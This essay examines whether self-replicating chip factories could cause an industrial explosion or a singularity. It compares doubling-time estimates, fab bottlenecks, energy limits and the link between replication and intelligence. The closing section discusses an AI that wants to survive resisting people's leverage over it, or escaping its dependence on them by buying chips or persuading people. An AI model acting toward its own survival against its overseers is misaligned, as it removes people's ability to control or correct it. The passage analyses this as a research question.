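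Commenters on *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised this problem. One had thought advanced chips would probably be the main bottleneck and doubted that money could expand such a complicated industry quickly. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are a small fraction of the equipment an economy needs, and that it can make up for long lead times by making the slow industry bigger. He acknowledged that his figures might miss a bottleneck inside a larger industry, and planned to check.

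The two-industry example illustrates his point about lead times. Suppose chipmakers need ten times as many machines as before, their fabs take two years to start working, or both.

| Machines needed per dollar of yearly chip output | Fabs work at once | Fabs take two years |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 9.5 months | 12 months |
| $30 | 15 months | 20 months |

Even the worst combination only about doubles the doubling time, because the economy starts each fab two years before it needs the chips. So once an automated economy is growing steadily, slow and expensive fabs reduce its growth rate but don't stop it from growing, provided it can build them at all.

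The broad categories matter more for the transition from today's economy to steady growth. The second part of the series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, simulates this transition with only 71 industries. Machinery output doubles within months because the industry is small enough for the rest of the economy to support quickly. But "machinery" includes tractors, pumps and lithography machines. A tractor factory might well double its output in months, while ASML depends on mirrors that each take months to make and on a supplier that has already struggled to keep up. The tables also treat imports, such as Dutch lithography machines, as if American industry could make them.

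Another commenter asked whether the bottleneck applied to all chips or only the most advanced ones, since older kinds might be much easier to scale up. Scaling up older chips would help with the controllers in robots and machine tools, but Binder's computers use Nvidia's H100 accelerators, which come from an advanced fab.

### A Samsung engineer's estimate

An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States reached a very different figure. Industry forecasts have capacity for the most advanced chips growing 14% a year. He thinks that if an AI able to do all digital office work ten times as fast as people arrived tomorrow, even with capable humanoid robots, growth would rise to between 16.8% and 18.2% a year over the next two to three years. At those rates, capacity would double in 4.1 to 4.5 years instead of 5.3.

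His reason is that much of the work is waiting. He cites several physical limits.

- Customers wait 12 to 18 months for an EUV machine. Assembling one takes four or five months, or seven to nine including installation.
- Raising the yield of a new process has usually taken one to two years, and AI would still have to wait months for each batch of wafers.
- Some faults appear only when a fab is processing a thousand wafers a day, so small trials don't reveal them.
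- New equipment has to run for weeks or months before its slower failures show up.
- Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and builders can't install equipment until the structure is ready.

He thinks robots would add little because fabs already run automatically apart from maintenance and repair, and companies can train new technicians within months or a couple of years. The robots would also need months of testing, since one wrong seal could ruin a lot of expensive production.

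These limits are real, but they don't imply the figure of 20% to 30% faster growth, which he says is ultimately a guess. Most of them are delays, and a delay doesn't by itself limit how many fabs or machines people can build at the same time. For example, waiting a month for concrete to dry doesn't stop people from building a hundred fabs at once. The limited supply of EUV machines is a better reason to expect slow growth, because every advanced fab needs them and only ASML sells them.

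His post gives ASML's output of these machines as about 65 a quarter in one place and about 65 a year in another. The yearly figure is much closer to ASML's annual results, which list 53 EUV machines sold in 2023 and 44 in 2024. The quarterly figure may count all the new lithography machines ASML sells, most of which are DUV. He also writes that he would change his mind if AI helped ASML go from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years, which makes sense only if 65 is the yearly figure.

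### Different questions, different answers

The estimates disagree less than they seem to, because they are about different situations.

| Estimate | Situation | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung engineer | The next two to three years, with AI doing office work | Capacity for advanced chips | 4.1 to 4.5 years |
| Binder, transition | Today's economy immediately after full automation | Energy output | About 4 years, then about 2 |
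| Davidson and Hadshar | Full automation with today's technology | Robots and factories | About 1 year |
| Binder, steady growth | An automated economy that has already reorganised | All industrial output | About 1 year |
| Binder, new methods | The same, with methods chosen for cheap robot labour | All industrial output | 4 to 8 months |

The engineer asks what AI could do for an industry that otherwise stays much as it is. Davidson and Hadshar, like Binder in his steady-growth case, ask what happens after robots can do every job, including those at ASML, Zeiss and their suppliers. Both answers could be right, the engineer's before that point and the others' after it. Over ten years, capacity grows about fivefold at 18% a year and about a thousandfold if it doubles every year.

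They do disagree about what happens in between. If all industrial output doubled every year and lithography machines kept pace, ASML's output would rise from 65 machines a year to 260 in two years, well past the engineer's threshold. The first few years after robots entered the factories of ASML and its suppliers would be a good test of the forecasts of yearly doubling. If production there rose slowly even though labour was cheap, those forecasts would be wrong for advanced chips, at least at the start.

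Binder also argues that a few jobs that machines can't do wouldn't slow growth for long. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This argument works for jobs that many people can learn, but less well for chipmaking, where the remaining task might be finding a flaw in an EUV mirror, which a former office worker might need years to learn. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue more generally that such weak links, tasks that hold back everything that depends on them, restrain explosive growth.

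None of these calculations gives the probability of full automation. The person who shared Moorhouse (2026), an interview with Binder, on an online forum similarly commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

### Energy and materials

In Binder's simulation, energy is the slowest important industry to expand, because power stations need a lot of equipment and the economy already uses so much electricity. Oil would also run short. By Binder's figures, about 1,500 billion barrels of recoverable oil remain, roughly as much as people have used so far. Building enough new industry to double the economy would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels with today's methods, and there isn't enough oil to make the economy five times as large. Coal would last much longer, but burning it would do great damage to the climate.

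An economy that ran on solar power and batteries at the prices expected for 2030 would double in about 18 months. One that ran on nuclear power would double in about 17 months, and one that ran on fossil fuels would double in under 11, before allowing for the rising cost of those fuels. The solar figure includes only four hours of battery storage. A commenter thought this was far too little and Binder agreed, so solar growth may well be slower.

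Most metals would be less of a constraint. Iron and aluminium are plentiful. Copper ore now contains about 0.5% copper on average. An economy ten times as large would have to use ore with about 0.15%, which takes roughly three times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. Below about 0.1%, the copper is bound up in the minerals of ordinary rock, and extracting it could take hundreds of times as much energy. However, aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. In Binder's calculation, these extra requirements barely slow growth because mining is such a small part of the economy.

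Chip-making requires only small amounts of most materials, but they must be extremely pure, and a shortage of one can stop production. One commenter calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Gold is useful in electronics, although manufacturers would use less of it if the price rose. A table that measures materials in dollars is a poor guide to such shortages, because even a very cheap input can have no substitute.

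The supply of sunlight eventually limits growth on Earth. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that world energy use could rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which is 10 to 13 doublings. At one doubling a year, that would take 10 to 13 years. Producing much more energy than the Earth receives from the Sun would make the planet too hot to live on, so further growth would have to take place in space.

A replicator that used simpler chips would reach its limit sooner. If its 90 nm chips needed 20 to 650 times as much energy as modern accelerators for the same work, it would have only 1/20 to 1/650 as much computing power from the same energy supply, a loss of four to nine doublings.

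## Whether replication shows intelligence

A doubling time measures how quickly machines could multiply, but the singularity hypothesis is mostly about how intelligent they become. In the version that the philosopher David Thorstad describes, the intelligence of artificial agents has to grow. By this standard, a planet covered in self-copying chip factories wouldn't count as a singularity if the AI running them never became more intelligent. It might still be a catastrophe, since people can lose control of things that don't think, such as weeds and viruses.

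This suggests an objection to the idea that hardware replication leads to a singularity.

1. A machine that copies its hardware has carried out a plan for building itself.
2. Human-level intelligence is the ability to solve a wide range of new problems, including ones that no plan foresaw.
3. A machine can carry out a plan without being able to solve problems outside it.
4. So a machine that copies its hardware doesn't need to have human-level intelligence.

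The usual definition of self-replication doesn't require a device to understand anything. Freitas and Merkle call a manufacturing device self-replicating when its specified output is identical to the device itself. They don't restrict the inputs, which could be pure elements, ready-made gears or finished computer chips.

The objection applies to Schmidhuber's idea that robots building robots are a path to superintelligence. It doesn't affect Good's argument, which starts with a machine that is already intelligent. Other defenders of the intelligence explosion don't rely on hardware either. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) decline to assume that hardware trends determine progress in software, or that faster computers necessarily think faster.

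### Replicators that don't think

People seem to make this objection more often in conversation than in print. The closest published version is probably Freitas and Merkle's comparison of the information needed to describe a replicator with the information needed to store a mind. For a wide variety of replicators, their upper estimates range from 10<sup>2</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> bits. The human genome has about 6 billion bits, but it is so repetitive that it might compress to under 100 million. They estimate that a human-level intelligence takes up between a hundred and a trillion times as much as that.

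The table compares some replicators with a language model. The first figure is an estimate by the mathematician John Kemeny. Freitas and Merkle report it along with his count of at least 32,000 parts for the machine's body.

| System | Size of description | Copies its hardware? | Solves many kinds of new problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's machine with floating parts | 150,000 bits | In theory | No |
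| *E. coli*, a gut bacterium | 9 million bits | Yes | No |
| Human being | 6 billion bits | Yes | Yes, after years of learning |
| NASA's lunar factory | 272 billion bits | On paper | Only as far as its designers provide |
| Language model with 70 billion weights | 1.1 trillion bits | No | Yes, though not every kind |

A weakness of the comparison is that the genome describes a body that grows a human brain. A fairly short description can therefore produce intelligence, as long as the brain can learn the rest, so a short plan doesn't prove that a replicator is stupid.

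Actual replicators are better evidence. *E. coli* has no neurons, yet it can copy itself in about 20 minutes. In *Self-Reproducing Ideas*, Gershenfeld cites an even simpler case from 1959, in which the geneticist Lionel Penrose cut blocks with hooks on them, laid them in a tray and shook it. The blocks stayed separate until he added two that were already hooked together, which tilted their neighbours so that they hooked together in the same way. Freitas and Merkle also mention replicators made of Lego. Human reproduction mostly doesn't use intelligence either, since parents don't need to understand embryology to have a baby.

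Intelligence also occurs without hardware replication. AI systems in 2026 can do advanced mathematics, but they run on chips that human industry made.

These examples show that neither ability requires the other. They are weaker evidence that a system could make advanced chips without being intelligent, because Penrose's blocks and bacteria don't have to run anything like a fab.

### Could a fixed plan run a fab?

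A bacterium does not need to think because evolution has already solved most of the problems it meets. The chip industry has had only a few decades of trial and error, and its machines still break down in unexpected ways. A supporter of the hypothesis could reply that machines able to run a fab, repair it and build another without people would have to be about as good as human engineers. Tracing ruined wafers to a cooling hose of the wrong length, for example, is the sort of new problem that takes intelligence to solve.

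A commenter on *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the proposal for the Autofac, made a similar point about much simpler equipment. The commenter considers the AI that runs the Autofac its key part, because no AI in use can handle a machinist's routine chores, such as changing worn cutting tools and clearing tangled steel shavings. The commenter's former employer had spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its production.

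How much intelligence a fab needs depends on how much people can write down in advance. The fab in the earlier example has 1,000 machines that need five repairs an hour, or 43,800 a year. If engineers write a manual that covers 99% of these repairs, and robots follow it perfectly, 438 faults a year remain. If each of those permanently disables a machine, the fab loses about a third of its machines in the first year. With a manual that covers 99.9%, it loses about 4%.

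A replicator might tolerate such losses. It could scrap a machine with a strange fault, rather than diagnose it, and build another from the plan, much as a colony of bacteria replaces cells that die. To some extent, then, replication can take the place of problem solving. An industry that could double every year could lose a third of its machines and still grow.

Scrapping machines doesn't help if the same fault affects every copy. If a new batch of a chemical contains an impurity that the manual doesn't mention, the replacement machines will have a low yield too. A replicator that spread to new places would run into more of these problems.

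Successful replication would be stronger evidence of intelligence in some cases than in others. If machines copied one fab on the site next door, using a manual written by thousands of engineers, most of the credit would belong to the engineers. Machines that kept their industry going for decades, moved it to new sites and coped with changes in materials would almost certainly be good engineers themselves. An observer could test this by removing pages from the manual or switching to a different gas supplier, then checking whether the yield recovered.

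Even good engineering is only part of human-level intelligence. In *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), a special report in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks listed four abilities a true general AI would need: a two-year-old's ability to recognise objects, a four-year-old's language, a six-year-old's dexterity and an eight-year-old's social understanding. A robot that repairs pumps needs good eyes and hands but could probably manage without much social understanding.

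This reply also doesn't support hardware replication as a path to human-level AI. If only human-level AI can copy a fab, that AI has to exist before the copying starts, so the copying can't produce it.

### More copies and better minds

Self-copying fabs might still make an existing AI more intelligent by supplying more computing power. AI has improved a great deal as developers have used more of it. In Zorpette and Horgan's special report, the psychologist Steven Pinker rejected this kind of reasoning, saying that processing power is "not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems".

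Extra chips can run more copies of the same AI, which helps in the same way as giving a robot more retries. A hundred copies trying a problem independently raise a 1% chance of solving it to 63%, but a one-in-a-million chance to only 0.01%. If the AI can't find the solution at all, more copies don't help. Somebody also has to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a formal proof but hard for a new manufacturing process. Copies can do more if they divide up a project, as the engineers who developed EUV machines did, but they may still not produce a good design if the AI is a poor engineer.

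Extra chips can also train a better AI. For language models, the error in predicting text falls roughly according to

error = E + k / C<sup>x</sup>

where E is the error that no model can avoid, C is the computing power used in training, and k and x are constants. Published estimates suggest that x is about 0.15 to 0.18 if developers increase the size of the model and the amount of text together. Ten doublings of computing power then remove about two-thirds of the avoidable error. They also require at least 30 times as much text, which a chip factory can't supply. It is hard to say how much more intelligent the model becomes, because fairly small reductions in error have sometimes come with large gains in ability.

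In a 2025 experiment, training a model improved its score much more than running many copies of it did. The Chinese company DeepSeek used trial and error to train a model called R1-Zero to solve problems, which raised its score on an American school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%. The company then had the trained model answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised the score to 86.7%.

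More training of this kind eventually stops helping. In October 2025 a team from Meta and several universities reported experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. As computing power increased, scores followed an S-shaped curve and flattened out at a level that depended on the training method. More chips brought a model's scores closer to that level, but going beyond it took a better method.

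Both results support the view that more chips improve AI if developers also have suitable methods and data. Pinker was right that processing power isn't enough, but it has turned out to matter more than his remark suggests. He also compared the singularity to domed cities and jet packs, which futurists promised in his childhood but nobody delivered. Those failed predictions are a good reason not to believe in something merely because it is easy to imagine, but they aren't evidence that a singularity is impossible.

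Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and later a company that bases AI on the brain's neocortex, raised a different objection in the same special report. He argued that intelligence depends largely on experience and training, not just on brain size or algorithms. Developers can now produce some of that experience with computing power, for example by having a model attempt millions of mathematics problems and checking the answers automatically. Experience in chipmaking is harder to produce this way because wafers take months to make.

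Hawkins expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly. But he doesn't expect runaway growth, because exponential growth uses up exponentially more resources. This is clearly true of hardware replication but less clearly true of software, since a better algorithm can get more out of the same chips.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI could become dramatically more capable through software improvements, without waiting for factories. One objection is that AI research requires experiments, and a shortage of chips would limit how many can be run. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that there is a good chance the shortage won't slow progress much until a late stage. If so, AI could far surpass people before self-copying fabs made any difference.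 Hardware replication matters much more if the shortage slows progress early on.

### What if software is the hard part?

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg considered this possibility in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). They started from an argument that several AI researchers had made. According to this argument, computers will soon offer more processing power than a human brain at a low price, and somebody will probably develop the software for human-level AI within two decades after that. Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

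The argument's weak point is the assumption that cheap hardware will lead to good software. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of a talk on the subject, Sandberg (2010) wrote that better hardware had helped AI with chess, text processing and computer vision, but that better software had often helped more. He added that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in AI.

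They reasoned that some research has to happen in sequence. Researchers can't design the next experiment until they have the results of the last one, and important ideas are rare. Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people could achieve in one year what 1,000 people could achieve in ten. If he was right, even a vast number of new chips might not bring human-level AI much closer.

But those chips would affect what happened afterwards. If the software is easy to develop, human-level AI arrives as soon as the best computers can run it. Little computing power is then left over, so the number of AIs can grow only as fast as the hardware. If the software takes longer, hardware keeps improving in the meantime, and by the time the software is ready there is enough hardware to run many copies, or faster and larger versions. Sandberg calls this surplus a "hardware overhang".

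Self-copying chip factories could make this overhang much larger. The table shows how many human-level AIs could run on the first day if computing power started at enough for exactly one and kept doubling while researchers worked on the software.

| Years until the software arrives | Computing power doubles every 2 years | Computing power doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 |
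| 10 | 32 | 1,024 |

So unintelligent replicators could make a later advance in software more abrupt. Salamon (2011) points out that developers could use surplus hardware to run an AI faster instead of running more copies, so that it thought much faster than people from the start. Sandberg concluded that an early singularity would probably be gradual and a late one sudden, and that a sudden one would be more dangerous because societies would have little time to prepare.

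Parts of Sandberg's argument are now out of date. The link between hardware and AI performance has been much stronger since the 2010s than in the decades he looked at. He also assumed that the first human-level AI would use nearly all the computing power its developers could afford, leaving little for copies. Training a large AI model now takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the computers that trained it can run a great many copies afterwards. Forethought expects that shortly after AI can automate AI research, AI researchers could outnumber leading human ones by orders of magnitude. Even an early singularity might therefore be more sudden than Sandberg expected.

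### Selection and von Neumann's threshold

Evolution produced human intelligence from very simple replicators, so perhaps it could do the same with self-replicating machines. If copies differ slightly and pass their differences on, the ones that multiply fastest will become more common. Over many generations, useful changes can add up without anyone designing them.

Von Neumann thought that machines above a certain level of complexity could make others as complicated as themselves or more so, while machines below it could only make simpler things, as a lathe makes screws. His constructor can build something more complicated than itself because it stays the same size however long its instruction tape is. A constructor with 1,000 parts could build a machine with 10,000 parts if it had a long enough tape. A change in the tape can therefore lead to a more complicated descendant.

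The threshold makes growth in complexity possible but doesn't cause it, because nothing in the constructor writes a longer or better tape. Von Neumann had no exact measure of complexity and never calculated where the threshold lies. It also isn't a threshold for intelligence, since bacteria are above it and most of their descendants are still bacteria after more than three billion years.

Selection can even make replicators simpler. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put the genetic material of a virus into a test tube with the enzyme and building blocks it needed for copying. They repeatedly moved a small sample to a fresh tube, which favoured molecules that copied themselves quickly. After 74 transfers, the molecules had lost 83% of their length. They no longer had to infect anything, so the genes for infection only slowed their copying. A self-copying factory that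 could buy its chips might similarly do better with a smaller, less intelligent controller.

Selection among factories would also be slow. Roughly a quarter of a million generations separate people from the ancestors they share with chimpanzees, and those ancestors already had large brains. At one generation a year, machines would need a quarter of a million years to go through that many. Machines might not vary much either, because computers can correct nearly every error when they copy a description. A program that evolves inside a computer can go through thousands of generations in a day, but this doesn't require copying hardware.

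Machines could improve much faster if they designed their successors instead of waiting for lucky errors. *The Next Evolution*, a chapter from a history of self-replicating machines, describes this idea in early science fiction but reports finding no serious scientific study of self-designing machines. AI agents have since started designing processors and improving parts of their own software. But designing a successor requires intelligence, so self-design can't explain how unintelligent replicators would become intelligent.

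Designing a better machine is also harder than copying one because the designer has to know what counts as better. A machine that copies itself can compare the copy with the original. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation at Stanford on self-improving AI, told Schlak that verification is the real gap on the way to autonomous systems. If an AI can't tell whether its new version is better, self-improvement may stop after one round. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who co-founded a company to build self-improving AI, is more optimistic. In July 2026 he put the chance of achieving it at about 10% within two years and 50% within five.

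The AI researcher J. S. Hall asked whether learning machines have a threshold of their own, above which a program can improve itself without limit. The self-improving programs he knew of had all eventually stopped improving, but he didn't think this settled whether every possible program would. If there is such a threshold, it depends on how well a program learns, and copying a program below it wouldn't necessarily produce one above it.

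### Intelligence that still depends on people

An AI might also become far more intelligent than people without being able to make its own chips. It would then depend on human industry to keep running. If a tenth of its chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, it would have about 35% left after ten years and 12% after twenty. It would probably stop working much sooner, because power stations and cooling systems also need maintenance.

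In Zorpette and Horgan's special report, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore pointed out that people evolved hands as well as intellect. He didn't see how machines would close the overall gap with people, even if they became more capable intellectually.

In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), the computer scientist Hiroshi Yamakawa tried to estimate how long AI would take to become independent. With help from ChatGPT, he listed 21 technologies that AI would need to survive without people, including self-repair, an energy supply, the upkeep of chip factories and self-replication. He then had chatbots rate the difficulty of each one from 1 (would take a few years at most) to 5 (might take more than a century). They rated each technology for four situations: AI with people on site, with remote help, alone on Earth and alone in space.

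In four of the five runs, the ratings rose as human help decreased, and self-replication was among the hardest technologies. Those runs suggested that AI would need more than a century to become independent in space without help. Two of them gave estimates of several decades to a century on Earth for everything except self-replication and ethical abilities. The fifth run reversed the pattern and rated independence easiest for AI alone in space, where it might take only a few decades. Yamakawa suggests reasons such as plentiful solar energy and the absence of regulations, but the chatbot may have misread the scale.

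These dates are weak evidence, because the chatbots did no engineering analysis and one had no information from after September 2021. Yamakawa warns against trusting their predictions too much, and he thinks they overlooked how much AI could speed up research on its own software. But his list is a useful reminder that surviving takes many abilities besides intelligence.

Yamakawa suggests that people could use AI's dependence on them as leverage, and might deliberately delay technologies that would end that dependence. He adds that an AI that wanted to survive might resist. But an AI that could earn money or persuade people might not need to resist, because it might be able to buy its chips from TSMC, as Nvidia does. Its dependence would give people power over it only if they were able and willing to stop supplying it.
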